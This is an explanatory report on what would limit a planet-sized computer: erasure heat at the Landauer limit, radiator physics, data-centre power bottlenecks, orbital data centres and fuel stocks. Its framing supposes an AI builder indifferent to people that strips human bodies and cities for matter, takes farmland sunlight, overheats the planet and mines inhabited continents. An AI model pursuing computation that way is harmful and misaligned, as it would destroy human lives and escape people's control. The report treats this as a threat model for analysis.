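# What would limit a planet-sized computer: energy, matter, cooling or error correction

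## What does it mean for one resource to limit a computer?

A planet-sized computer is computing hardware that uses a large share of a planet's matter, or of the power and cooling available to a planet. Nobody is close to building one, but any such machine would need power, material, a way to shed heat and a way to repair its own errors, and known physics is enough to estimate the limits on each. Which limit it reached first would matter to people because the builder would look for more of whatever was short. A builder short of matter would have a reason to take apart anything that contains useful atoms, including human bodies and cities. If energy were short, the obvious target would be the sunlight that crops grow on. And a machine without enough cooling could make the planet too hot to live on, even if the builder took nobody's atoms.

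This report assumes that the builder is an AI that can construct things on this scale, is indifferent to people, and wants more computation than it has. Whether such an AI will ever exist is a separate question. The assumption matters because an AI that could finish its job on a warehouse of chips would never come near a physical limit.

### One scarce thing at a time

Suppose a data center has 120,000 chips and a power line that delivers 100 megawatts. Each chip draws one kilowatt and does 10¹⁵ operations per second. These numbers are invented but not unreasonable. The line can power only 100,000 chips, so the machine's throughput, or total operations per second, is 10²⁰. Adding a thousand chips would not increase the throughput, but adding a megawatt would power a thousand idle chips and add 10¹⁸ operations per second.

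Power is the binding constraint in this building, meaning that more power would raise output but more of any other resource would not. The marginal value of a resource is how much extra computation one more unit of it allows. Here it is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a kilowatt and zero for a chip. Both values change once the power supply passes 120 megawatts, because every chip is then running and extra power adds no computation without more chips.

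If N chips each do f operations per second, at ε joules per operation, on a supply of P watts, their total throughput is the smaller of N × f and P/ε. Cooling adds another limit of the same form. Published estimates for giant machines often keep only the power term. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, counts operations as P/ε and notes that the number and speed of the devices do not affect the result. The same paper lists Bradbury's "Matrioshka brain", a well-known design of nested shells around a star, at 10⁴² operations per second, which is just 10²⁶ watts divided by 10⁻¹⁶ joules. This method gives a fair upper limit, but it assumes that the builder can find enough matter for the hardware and enough radiator to cool it.

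In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) multiplies a civilization's power by the share it spends on computing and by the operations its hardware performs per joule, then asks whether energy or efficiency will be the binding constraint over the coming decade. Raising any factor raises the product, so neither can bind in the strict sense, and the question becomes which will be harder to raise. By Sharma's figures, data centers used about 0.24% of the world's primary energy in 2024, so the physical supply of energy does not limit machine computation today. People have other uses for that energy, which the AI assumed here would not care about.

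Treating one resource as scarce and several others as idle is also a simplification. Chips generally use less energy per operation when they run slower, so an operator with spare chips but no spare power can run more chips at a lower clock speed on the same power and get somewhat more done. An extra chip therefore still has a small value when power is the limit.

### Stocks and flows

Energy is an amount, measured in joules, and power is a rate, measured in watts, or joules per second. Gurses estimates that data centers used 1.75 × 10¹⁸ joules of electricity in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts.

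A planet's iron and fuel are stocks, which remain until someone uses them, while sunlight is a flow, which arrives at a fixed rate and can't be recovered later if it isn't captured. A builder can use fuel at a steady rate, but only until it runs out. Fuel that yields 10³⁰ joules can supply 10²⁰ watts for about 300 years, or 10²¹ watts for about 30. Whether fuel is scarce therefore depends partly on how long the machine has to run, which doesn't matter for sunlight on any ordinary timescale.

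Another difference between matter and energy is that a computer can reuse its matter indefinitely but can use useful energy only once. A worn-out processor still contains practically all its atoms, and a builder with enough energy can melt it down and make another. Energy is conserved too, but electricity that passes through a chip becomes waste heat, and no engine can turn heat at the temperature of its surroundings back into work.

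Cooling depends at first on a stock, the heat a computer and its coolant can absorb, and later on a flow, the rate at which heat gets out. A one-kilowatt chip in ten liters of water at 20 °C would bring the water to boiling point in about 56 minutes (calculated for this reference, ignoring losses from the tank). After that, the tank no longer helps. The physicist Jess Riedel makes the general point in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020) that the spare parts of a brain or computer can absorb only a finite amount of entropy (loosely, disorder), after which it has to go into the environment. A bigger machine can absorb more heat, but if it runs for long enough, the flow still limits it.

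### The least heat from erasing a bit

Thermodynamics sets a minimum amount of heat that one class of operations must release. The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed this minimum in 1961.

Start with a memory that holds one bit, a 0 or a 1, each equally likely. Entropy depends on the number of states a system might be in, through the formula S = k ln W, where W is the number of equally likely states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Two possible states give the memory an entropy of k ln 2. Now reset it to 0, whatever it held before. One state is left, ln 1 is zero, and the memory has lost k ln 2 of entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they take in heat Q. Hence Q/T is at least k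 ln 2, and

Q ≥ kT ln 2.

This is the Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, it is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one watt would be enough for 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per second. In the Open Philanthropy notes, Riedel treats the result as little more than a restatement of the definition of temperature. Temperature is the energy needed per unit of entropy added to a heat bath.

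Erasing a bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature at which the heat finally leaves the computer. Gurses notes that this minimum still depends on the radiator's temperature if a refrigerator pumps heat from a cold chip to a warm radiator.

Resetting a memory is the simplest example of an irreversible operation, a step that destroys information about the previous state. Many ordinary logic operations are irreversible too. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. The derivation does not cover steps that a machine can undo, and reversible computing relies on such steps.

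Physicists have tested the limit on single bits. In *Information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) describe a memory made from a silica bead two micrometers across, suspended in water. A laser switching rapidly between two spots about a micrometer apart created two wells that could hold the bead, the left for 0 and the right for 1. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser until the barrier between the wells was only 2.2 kT high, low enough for the bead to hop across about every ten seconds. They then moved the cell of water so that drag pushed the bead to the left, and raised the barrier again. In the runs they considered well tuned, the bead ended up in the left well at least 95% of the time, wherever it had started.

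They filmed the bead, calculated the heat from its path, and averaged over a few hundred repeats at each setting. Slower erasures gave off less heat. The heat above the limit was roughly 8.15 kT divided by the length of the push in seconds, so a ten-second push released a bit more than twice the limit. Their fit, extrapolated to an infinitely slow push, gave 0.72 kT, compared with the theoretical 0.693 kT. Each measured point had an uncertainty of about 0.15 kT. Some single runs released less heat than the limit, and in a few the bead absorbed heat. These runs don't violate the limit, because it applies to averages.

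*Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports a similar test on tiny magnetic islands in a thin film, which are much closer to a practical storage device than a bead in water. The measured heat agreed with the limit to within two standard deviations.

The bead experiment counts only the heat that the bead gave to the water. The laser ran at about 15 milliwatts during the push, which over ten seconds is 0.15 joules, or roughly 10¹⁹ times that heat (calculated for this reference). That is reasonable for a test of the principle, but a computer built this way would be extremely inefficient.

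### What real chips pay

In *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024) call the limit "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers". A device can reach it only if its designer can use any physical process, including infinitely slow ones. Real designers face restrictions, and nearly every restriction creates extra entropy and therefore extra heat.

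Time is the easiest restriction to put into numbers. For a process that changes the probabilities of a system's states, the extra entropy in units of k is at least

(Σ|p_start − p_end|)² / 2A,

where the sum runs over the states and A is the average number of jumps between states along the way. Resetting a random bit makes the top of the fraction equal to 1. A memory with time for only one jump on average therefore pays at least half a kT more than the Landauer limit, while one with time for a hundred jumps might pay only 0.005 kT more (both calculated for this reference from that formula).

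A clocked chip also wastes energy because it repeats the same physical process every cycle while the statistics of its data drift, and a process that wastes nothing on one mix of data wastes energy on another. Wolpert and colleagues also point out that greater precision requires more dissipation, and that erasing bits one at a time when their values depend on each other dissipates more than the joint minimum, even if each eraser is perfectly efficient on its own.

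The speed bound is far too small to explain the heat from a present-day chip. A conventional chip stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, and *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026) attributes the gap between such chips and the Landauer limit largely to the heat released when the capacitor discharges. Living cells operate much closer to that limit. By Gurses's figures, a ribosome, which builds proteins in a cell, uses about 22 kT for each bit of the sequence it follows, some 32 times the limit at 300 kelvin.

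Published figures for the gap between chips and the limit differ widely, mostly because they count different things. *Metastable Dynamical Computing with Energy Landscapes* (2026) puts the heat from present devices at around 10⁴ times the theoretical minimum. Gurses uses an industry roadmap's 2023 figure for a fast logic gate, 0.65 femtojoules (0.65 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which is 5.4 orders of magnitude above the limit at 300 kelvin, or roughly 230,000 times the limit. The energies collected in the same paper explain most of the spread. The ratios below were calculated for this reference at 300 kelvin.

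| What is counted | Energy per operation | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest single transistor | 0.032 fJ | about 11,000 |
| Fast logic gate driving three others | 0.65 fJ | about 230,000 |
| Practical circuit with its wiring | 3 fJ | about 1 million |
| El Capitan supercomputer, per bit of result | 260 fJ | about 90 million |

The gate is probably the fairest comparison with a single erasure, and the supercomputer the fairest guide to how much computing a builder gets per watt. The roadmap's later edition projects that a gate switching will still take 0.33 femtojoules from 2033, about half the 2023 figure. One watt now powers about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ gate switchings per second, against 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures at the limit, so a builder short of power could in principle gain as much from better gates as from collecting 230,000 times as much sunlight.

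### Was the limit ever proved?

John Norton, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, argues in *A Hot Mess* (2019) that Landauer made his principle plausible without demonstrating it, and that nobody had fixed this since. He objects to the first step of the derivation, which assigns the memory an entropy of k ln 2 because it might hold a 0 or a 1. A memory that wandered between 0 and 1 couldn't store anything. A working memory stays in one state before the reset and one state after it, and the two have the same entropy. The probability of one half describes somebody's ignorance of the data, but Boltzmann's formula needs the share of time that the system spends in each state. On this view, the heat in the standard derivations comes from the procedure physicists choose, which lowers the barrier between the two states and lets the bit wander, and not from the logic of erasing.

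The physicists Andrew Jordan and Sreenath Manikandan replied in a letter that Inference (2019) printed with Norton's answer. They imagine a particle in one of N wells. When the barriers between the wells drop, the particle spreads over all of them, which creates k ln N of entropy. An operator then pushes the particle slowly back into the leftmost well, raises the barriers and releases the push. The slow push takes work of kT ln N, which comes out as heat, whatever the shape of the wells or the route. So they agree with Norton about where the entropy arises, but they deny that a designer could skip the step that creates it. They argue that moving the particle straight to the leftmost well takes a different move for each starting well, so somebody must know where the particle is. That knowledge is itself a memory, so this only moves the problem. Norton answered that their argument describes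 how today's computers work and is not a proof about every possible device.

That was a fair complaint in 2019, but it has less force now. Myrvold (2024), in *A Simple Derivation of the Landauer Bound*, considers any single, preset procedure that takes two distinguishable states to the same final state, in contact with a heat bath that starts out uncorrelated with the memory. If the procedure dissipates D₁ from one state and D₂ from the other, then

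e^(−D₁/kT) + e^(−D₂/kT) ≤ 1.

A designer can reduce the energy one of the two requires only by increasing the energy the other requires, and if both require the same amount, each requires at least kT ln 2. Norton's position has also changed. Norton (2025), in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, derives a minimum of k ln 2 of entropy for what the paper calls strong erasure, a single procedure that leaves no trace of the old value in the surroundings. Weak erasure, which does leave a trace, has no such minimum. But Norton knows of no procedure for weak erasure in which the only trace is a slight difference in how much the surroundings warm up.

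Norton's other objection still stands, and it has the opposite implication. At the scale of molecules, any step can run backwards by chance, and the odds that it stays completed depend on how much entropy it creates. Odds of 20 to 1 require k ln 20 of entropy, about 3k, which is more than four times Landauer's k ln 2. Every step must create this much, whatever logical operation it performs. Jordan and Manikandan think that a suitable design with outside work can avoid this requirement. Norton replies that the equipment doing the work fluctuates too. *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"* (Myrvold and Norton, 2023) explains that both of their analyses can hold because Myrvold leaves out the entropy created in the equipment that drives the change, while Norton counts it.

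For a planet-sized computer, kT ln 2 is safe to use as the minimum heat for strong erasure, though Norton may well be right that no machine could reach it. If each step must succeed with odds of 10²⁰ to 1 in its favor, Norton's formula requires creating about 46k of entropy per step, or 66 times the Landauer limit. That is still about 3,400 times less heat than the 0.65-femtojoule gate gives off (calculated for this reference at 300 kelvin). The dispute affects how efficient the best possible machine could be, but either way there is a lot of room to improve on present ones.

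### Getting the heat out

On the ground, air and water carry heat away from a chip, but they only move it somewhere else on the planet. The planet as a whole sits in a vacuum and can lose heat only by radiation. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the rate for a perfectly black surface:

P = AσT⁴,

where A is the area, T the absolute temperature, and σ a constant equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power. A black tabletop of one square meter at 27 °C, or 300 kelvin, radiates about 460 watts from its upper side. Nobody notices, because the walls and ceiling are at nearly the same temperature and send almost as much back. The dark sky sends back practically nothing. Gurses corrects for it by subtracting the fourth power of its temperature, 2.725 kelvin, and for a radiator at 300 kelvin that changes the answer by less than one part in a hundred million. Sunlight falling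 on the radiator is another matter.

The heat a radiator sheds rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so doubling the temperature lets it shed sixteen times as much. The minimum energy per erasure, the Landauer limit, only doubles, so the same radiator could support eight times as many erasures per second. This gives a builder a reason to run the machine hot when radiator area is scarce and cold when power is scarce.

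## What limits the largest computers being built now?

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. That was about 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh used worldwide, according to the total in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that data centers will use 950 TWh in 2030. The agency's November outlook projects 1,000 TWh for that year, which Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports as a possible doubling.

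Data centers are likely to use about 1,000 TWh in 2030, an average of 114 gigawatts. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) puts the sunlight that reaches Earth at about 5.5 million exajoules a year and assumes that 30% of it reflects back into space. The planet therefore absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, roughly a million times the data centers' average. If their power use kept growing by 17% a year, as it did in 2025, it would take another 88 years after 2030 to reach that level (calculated for this reference). Companies are nevertheless struggling to get enough power.

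### Queues and factories

Equipment shortages and waits for permission to connect to the grid limit the largest computers being built now. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts the waiting times for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines, memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor and its memory into one unit. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's work, gives lead times of five years for a gas turbine, two to three years for a transformer, and one to two years for high-end memory. The IEA expects the memory shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

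More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are waiting for grid connections worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. That total includes solar and wind farms waiting to supply power as well as data centers waiting to use it. The agency thinks better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could let in up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects in the near term, which suggests that the shortage is in grid connections rather than energy.

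Some developers in the United States have tried to avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. For a reliable supply, they need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center demands, by the IEA's estimate. Turbine orders had already jumped by 70% in 2025, so these developers may have to wait for turbines instead. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power, but only 5.6 gigawatts is under construction, according to *The IEA Weighs in*.

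The binding constraint differs between companies, since some are waiting for memory and others for transformers. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes the bottlenecks as limiting how fast data centers can expand in the near term, which is different from limiting how large they can get. Manufacturers could relieve most of the shortages by building more factories, but they have been cautious about doing so, presumably because they don't know how long the boom will last.

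### From the chip to the air

Cooling does not appear among these bottlenecks, although the chips produce intense heat. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, uses up to 700 watts on about 8.1 square centimeters of silicon. That is 86 watts per square centimeter, more than 600 times the intensity of sunlight above the atmosphere. If the bare silicon had to radiate this heat from one face, it would have to reach about 1,970 kelvin, which is above its melting point of 1,687 kelvin (calculated for this reference).

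So a cooling system has to spread the heat over a much larger area. The heat passes through the chip's casing into a metal cold plate, and liquid flowing through the plate carries it off. Heat flows only from hot to cold, so each stage has to be cooler than the one before. Modern chips slow themselves down at around 83 to 85 °C, and the liquid typically runs 15 to 25 °C cooler than the chip. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by the AI research group Forethought, concludes that the liquid can be no hotter than perhaps 40 to 60 °C.

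A rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, is about the size of a large refrigerator. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027. The agency compares the heat from one AI rack with that of 30 gas boilers, which would be 600 kilowatts at 20 kilowatts per boiler. To remove that heat while warming by 10 °C, water would have to flow through the rack at about 14 liters per second (calculated for this reference). Halving the temperature rise would double the required flow and more than double the pumps' power use.

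Outside the building, fans blow air over the warm pipes, or some of the water evaporates, and the atmosphere carries the heat away. According to Forethought, Google and Meta, among the most efficient operators, use about 7% to 10% of their electricity for cooling. Their data centers can release heat into the air because they are much smaller than the rest of the planet.

### Computers in orbit

A satellite has no air to blow over its pipes, so every watt it uses has to leave as radiation. But in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, it is almost always in sunlight, and a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. The satellite also needs no grid connection.

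Several companies are pursuing data centers in orbit. In early 2026, SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to operate up to a million data-center satellites. Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026) describes the company's first design, a 150-kilowatt satellite. A million satellites of this design would have a combined power of 150 gigawatts, more than the IEA expects all the world's data centers to use in 2030 (calculated for this report).

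The hardware flown so far is tiny by comparison. In 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one H100 chip. Google launched the test satellite for its Project Suncatcher on October 1, 2026. It is the size of a refrigerator and carries four of Google's own AI chips. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* that the company will experiment with it for a year. According to NPR's *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space* (2026), the chips can run an AI model for only 15 minutes at a time because of the heat. Presumably the satellite heats up faster than it can radiate the heat away and then has to cool down, like the chip in ten liters of water in the previous section.

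### A megawatt at 300 kelvin

How big a radiator would a satellite need to run without breaks? Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, works through a satellite that delivers one megawatt to its chips. Pumps, power conversion and communications take another 25%, so the radiator has to shed P = 1.25 megawatts. Its area is

A = P / (εησT⁴ − q).

Here ε is 0.90, because real surfaces radiate a little less than perfectly black ones, and η is 0.85, because the spacecraft blocks part of the radiator's view of space. The term q is the heat the radiator absorbs from the Sun, the Earth and the spacecraft, which Turyshev sets at 150 watts per square meter.

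Turyshev assumes a radiator temperature of 350 kelvin and calculates an area of 2,500 square meters. At 5 kilograms per square meter, the radiator would weigh 12.5 tonnes. With the same inputs at 300 kelvin, the area rises to 6,200 square meters and the mass to 31 tonnes (calculated for this reference). At the lower temperature, each square meter emits 46% less heat but still absorbs 150 watts, so the net heat it sheds falls by 60%.

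Turyshev's solar array for the same satellite covers 5,640 square meters and weighs 16.9 tonnes. The radiator is lighter than the solar array at 350 kelvin and almost twice as heavy at 300 kelvin. But 350 kelvin (77 °C) is hotter than Forethought's limit for the cooling liquid. At 50 °C, the radiator would cover 3,900 square meters and weigh about 19 tonnes according to the formula, close to the weight of the solar array.

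Forethought assumes a much lighter radiator. Its panels weigh 3.6 kilograms per square meter, including plumbing, and radiate from both faces, whereas Turyshev's formula counts only one. Forethought underestimates how much infrared radiation the panels absorb from Earth. White paint absorbs only 9% of sunlight, and Forethought applies the same figure to infrared, but a surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well. Correcting this adds about 7% to the radiator area needed at 300 kelvin. The table compares the two sets of assumptions for one megawatt of computing and 1.25 megawatts of heat. Except for Turyshev's results for the 350-kelvin radiator, the solar array and the packaging, the figures were calculated for this reference.

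| Part | Turyshev's assumptions | Forethought's assumptions, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Radiator at 300 K | 6,200 m², 31 t | 1,900 m², 6.8 t |
| Radiator at 350 K | 2,500 m², 12.5 t | 900 m², 3.3 t |
| Solar array | 5,640 m², 16.9 t | 10.5 to 22 t |
| Chip packaging, cold plates and local wiring | 3 to 12 t | not listed separately |

Silicon makes up very little of the computer's mass. A megawatt would run about 1,400 chips like the H100. At the standard wafer thickness of 0.775 millimeters, their processors would weigh about 2 kilograms in total, excluding memory (calculated for this reference). On Turyshev's assumptions, the 300-kelvin radiator and the solar array together weigh more than 20,000 times as much.

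Other designs widen the range further. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) describes a 5-kilogram radiator that sheds about 2 kilowatts, with the electronics at about 80 °C. At that rate, shedding 1.25 megawatts would take only about 3 tonnes of radiator. The radiators on the International Space Station shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so the same job would take 96 tonnes of them (both figures calculated for this reference). Part of the gap is because the station's radiators date from the 1990s and run much colder. Still, nobody has flown the lightweight kind at anything like this scale.

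A satellite may also be able to do without a separate radiator. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a 16-megawatt satellite with its chips spread across the back of the solar array, so that the array also does the cooling. A flat black panel facing the Sun at Earth's distance absorbs 1,361 watts per square meter, radiates from both faces, and settles at 331 kelvin, or 58 °C. If the panel turns a fifth of that sunlight into electricity and the chips turn the electricity into heat, it must still radiate 1,361 watts per square meter, so its average temperature doesn't change (calculated for this reference, ignoring heat from Earth). That temperature is near the top of the range present chips can tolerate but still within it, so a satellite with enough area to collect its power also has enough area to cool itself.

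### Radiators or rockets?

Engineers disagree about whether heat is the main obstacle to orbital data centers. Forethought thinks the main obstacle is launch cost. In its middle scenario, radiators make up 8% of the satellite's mass and about 2% of the total cost, less than data centers on the ground spend on cooling. It estimates that orbital data centers would cost the same as those on the ground if the launch price fell to around $100 per kilogram, from roughly $1,500 today. To reach that price, SpaceX would have to reuse each of its Starship rockets about ten times.

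Turyshev treats cooling as one of the main factors in the design, because radiators add mass and the operator pays for every kilogram. At 40 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt, computing in orbit competes with computing on the ground only if launching and building the satellite together cost less than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram, depending on the cost of the ground facility. At list price, a Falcon 9 launch alone costs about $3,360 per kilogram. Turyshev also argues that even with cheap launches, satellites serving customers on Earth would have to exchange enough data with the ground and last long enough to pay for themselves.

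These positions are closer than they sound, because the cost of launching a radiator is its mass times the price per kilogram. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching the heavy, 31-tonne radiator would cost about $47 million, far more than the $25.6 million that Forethought allows for a megawatt of computing hardware. At $100 per kilogram, it would cost $3.1 million (calculated for this reference). Forethought seems to be right that the launch price matters more, at least within this range of designs. If the price does fall that far, Forethought expects chip production to become the limit, so operators in orbit would be waiting for chips along with those on the ground.

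For computers on satellites, broken hardware is a much bigger problem than memory errors. A technician can replace a dead chip on the ground, but Forethought assumes that a satellite would go unrepaired and lose about 9% of its computing capacity a year, or 38% over five years. The panels and radiators that served the dead chips would sit idle. Radiation also flips bits in memory, but the standard error-correcting code needs only about 12.5% more storage.

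### From a megawatt to a planet

Most of today's shortages would not limit how large a computer could eventually become. Planning permission and nervous investors would not hold back an AI that was indifferent to people. Buyers wait five years for a turbine because there are too few turbine factories, and a builder that could make factories could make more of them. Such waits would affect how quickly a planet-sized machine could grow, which matters a great deal to anyone hoping to stop it.

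The launch price is not a physical limit either, and launching hardware is worthwhile in energy terms, whatever it costs in dollars. By Forethought's figures, a Starship burns about 4,500 tonnes of methane and oxygen to put 150 tonnes into orbit, or roughly 330 megajoules of fuel energy per kilogram delivered. A satellite with 40 kilograms of hardware per kilowatt would take about five months to supply that much energy to its chips (calculated for this reference, assuming 3.6 kilograms of oxygen per kilogram of methane and leaving out the energy needed to make the hardware).

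A computer in space would still have to spread out its heat. At 350 kelvin, a black surface radiates about 0.085 watts per square centimeter from each face, and an H100 chip produces 1,000 times as much heat per square centimeter. Each chip would therefore need a radiating area much larger than itself. In orbit, a builder can add that area along with the chips, so a thousand satellites are no harder to cool than one until they begin to shade or warm each other.

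Adding cooling equipment as a computer grows eventually stops working on the ground, because the planet's surface does not grow with it. The air can easily carry off 114 gigawatts, since that is only a millionth of the heat the Earth already sheds. A machine a million times larger would double the heat the planet must shed.

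## How much power could a planet-sized computer draw?

People used energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts (2 × 10¹³ watts) in 2024, according to figures in *Kardashev's Conundrum* (Gurovich, 2026). A computer that doubled the heat the planet has to shed would need about 6,000 times as much power. Sunlight could in principle supply it, since 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts arrive at the top of the atmosphere. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's total output of 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts.

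### Sunlight needs area

Earth's surface receives about 185 watts of sunlight per square meter, averaged over day and night, all latitudes and all weather. Solar panels that covered the entire planet, oceans included, and turned 20% of this into electricity would deliver 1.9 × 10¹⁶ watts (calculated for this reference). That is almost a thousand times present human energy use, but the panels would leave no light for crops.

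To collect more than that, the builder would need better panels or collectors in space. Enough collectors there would form a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors that orbit a star and capture much of its light.

Fuel needs no collecting area, and a builder can burn it as fast as it can build power plants, until the stock runs out.

### Burning rocks

Nachtrieb and Smith list the coal, oil and gas still in the ground at about 6.4 × 10²³ joules. That would last a thousand years at the present rate of human energy use, but only six weeks if used as fast as sunlight delivers energy to Earth.

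Their figure for uranium is much smaller, 5.6 × 10²¹ joules from 10.7 million tonnes, because present reactors use mainly uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of the natural metal. Breeder reactors convert the rest into plutonium, which they also burn. Complete fission yields about 8 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram, which would raise the uranium total to 9 × 10²³ joules, slightly more than the fossil fuels (calculated for this reference). Thorium could add perhaps three times as much again, based on the comparison in *Re-examining the Role of Nuclear Fusion in a Renewables-Based Energy Mix* (2021).

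These are estimates of ore that people might one day pay to mine. An AI that didn't care about prices could process ordinary rock. The continental crust weighs about 2.1 × 10²² kilograms and contains roughly 1.3 parts per million of uranium and 5.6 of thorium. Fissioning all of both metals would release about 1.2 × 10³¹ joules, and a kilogram of average rock would yield as much energy as burning 12 kilograms of gasoline (calculated for this reference, ignoring the energy needed to extract the metals). A builder that had fission but not fusion would have a reason to dig up the continents, even if people were living on them.

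### Deuterium from the sea

Extracting fusion fuel would do less damage to the land. Deuterium is hydrogen with a neutron in its nucleus, and a cubic meter of seawater contains about 33 grams of it. Nachtrieb and Smith multiply this by the volume of the oceans to get 2.27 × 10¹⁹ moles, or about 45 trillion tonnes.

When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they produce either tritium (hydrogen with two neutrons) and a proton, or helium-3 and a neutron. The tritium and helium-3 can each fuse with another deuterium nucleus. If all of the tritium and helium-3 also burns, six deuterium nuclei release 43.2 million electronvolts, or 694 billion joules per mole of deuterium. At that yield, the deuterium in the oceans could release 1.58 × 10³¹ joules, enough for 25 billion years at the present rate of human energy use. *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024) estimates that the deuterium in a liter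 of seawater holds as much energy as 300 liters of gasoline. Removing the deuterium would leave the sea almost unchanged, because only about one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium.

Most fusion projects today plan to burn deuterium with tritium. Tritium has a half-life of only 12.3 years, so a plant has to breed it from lithium, which is scarce. At 1,000 terawatts, which is less than 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth, the lithium-6 in ores would last about 60 years, according to *Potential technosignature from anomalously low deuterium/hydrogen (D/H) in planetary water* (2024). A planet-sized computer running on fusion would therefore need plants that burn deuterium alone. The same paper estimates that the conditions for this are about a hundred times harder to reach than those for burning deuterium with tritium. Nobody has built such a plant, though no known law of physics rules it out.

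### Why not ordinary hydrogen?

*Constraints on the abundance of 0.01c stellar engines in the Milky Way* (2020) gives 0.7% as the approximate share of ordinary hydrogen's mass that becomes energy when it fuses into helium. The oceans contain 1.55 × 10²⁰ kilograms of hydrogen. Fusing all of it would use up the oceans and release about 10³⁵ joules, more than 6,000 times the energy in the deuterium (calculated for this reference). A textbook problem that Dychko solves at College Physics Answers gives 10³⁴ joules, which is about ten times too low.

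It would also require a kind of reactor that nobody knows how to design. The first step of fusion in the Sun joins two protons into a deuterium nucleus, which requires one of them to turn into a neutron as they meet. That change depends on the weak nuclear force and almost never happens before the protons separate. *Stars and statistical physics* gives a value for the reaction's intrinsic strength that is more than 20 orders of magnitude smaller than for fusion reactions that don't need the weak force. A proton in the Sun's core goes around ten billion years before fusing this way. In his lecture slides *Energy in Everyday Life*, the astrophysicist Frank Timmes calls copying this reaction on Earth unfeasible and recommends starting with deuterium.

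The Sun produces so much power only because it is enormous. Averaged over its whole mass, it produces about 0.2 milliwatts per kilogram, thousands of times less than a human body. A one-gigawatt power plant with the same output per kilogram would need five billion tonnes of hydrogen (calculated for this reference). Hotter plasma would speed up the reaction, but not nearly enough to make such a plant practical.

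Stars somewhat heavier than the Sun mostly avoid the slow direct fusion of two protons by fusing protons onto carbon, which acts as a catalyst. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, suggests a related process for reactors floating deep inside Jupiter. Three helium nuclei would fuse into carbon, which would then fuse with two protons. Harry estimates that the giant planets hold enough of this mixture to release 4.9 × 10⁴⁰ joules. The helium step looks like the weak point because its intermediate product, beryllium-8, falls apart in about 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. A third helium nucleus has to arrive almost at once, and even in stars this happens only in very dense cores.

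### What growth does to a large stock

Twenty-five billion years of deuterium sounds inexhaustible, but that figure assumes that nobody ever uses more energy than today. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate how long it would last if use kept growing by a fixed percentage. For a stock R, present annual use D₀ and growth rate r, the fuel runs out after

t = k/r, where k = ln(rR/D₀ + 1).

They take D₀ as 633 exajoules a year (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). At 3% growth, k is 20.4 and the deuterium lasts about 680 years. At 15%, k is 22.0 and it lasts 147 years, until the 2170s. Their summary table rounds k to 20, which gives 667 and 133 years.

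When energy use grows exponentially, the size of the fuel stock has little effect on how long it lasts, because that time grows only with the logarithm of the stock. Being able to burn all the hydrogen in the oceans would add only about 290 years at 3% annual growth and 58 years at 15%. Half of the fuel is used during the last doubling of energy use, which takes less than five years at 15% growth (calculated for this reference).

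The arithmetic is right, but 15% is a poor guess for growth in the world's energy use. Data centers are growing at roughly that rate, but they use well under 1% of the total. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (2026) reports that world energy supply grew by 1.7% in 2025. Nachtrieb and Smith also simulated AI's demand growing at 15% and all other demand at 2%, in which case the deuterium runs out in 2200. That still requires data centers to keep up their recent growth for another 174 years. The paper gives several reasons why they might not, including electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training data.

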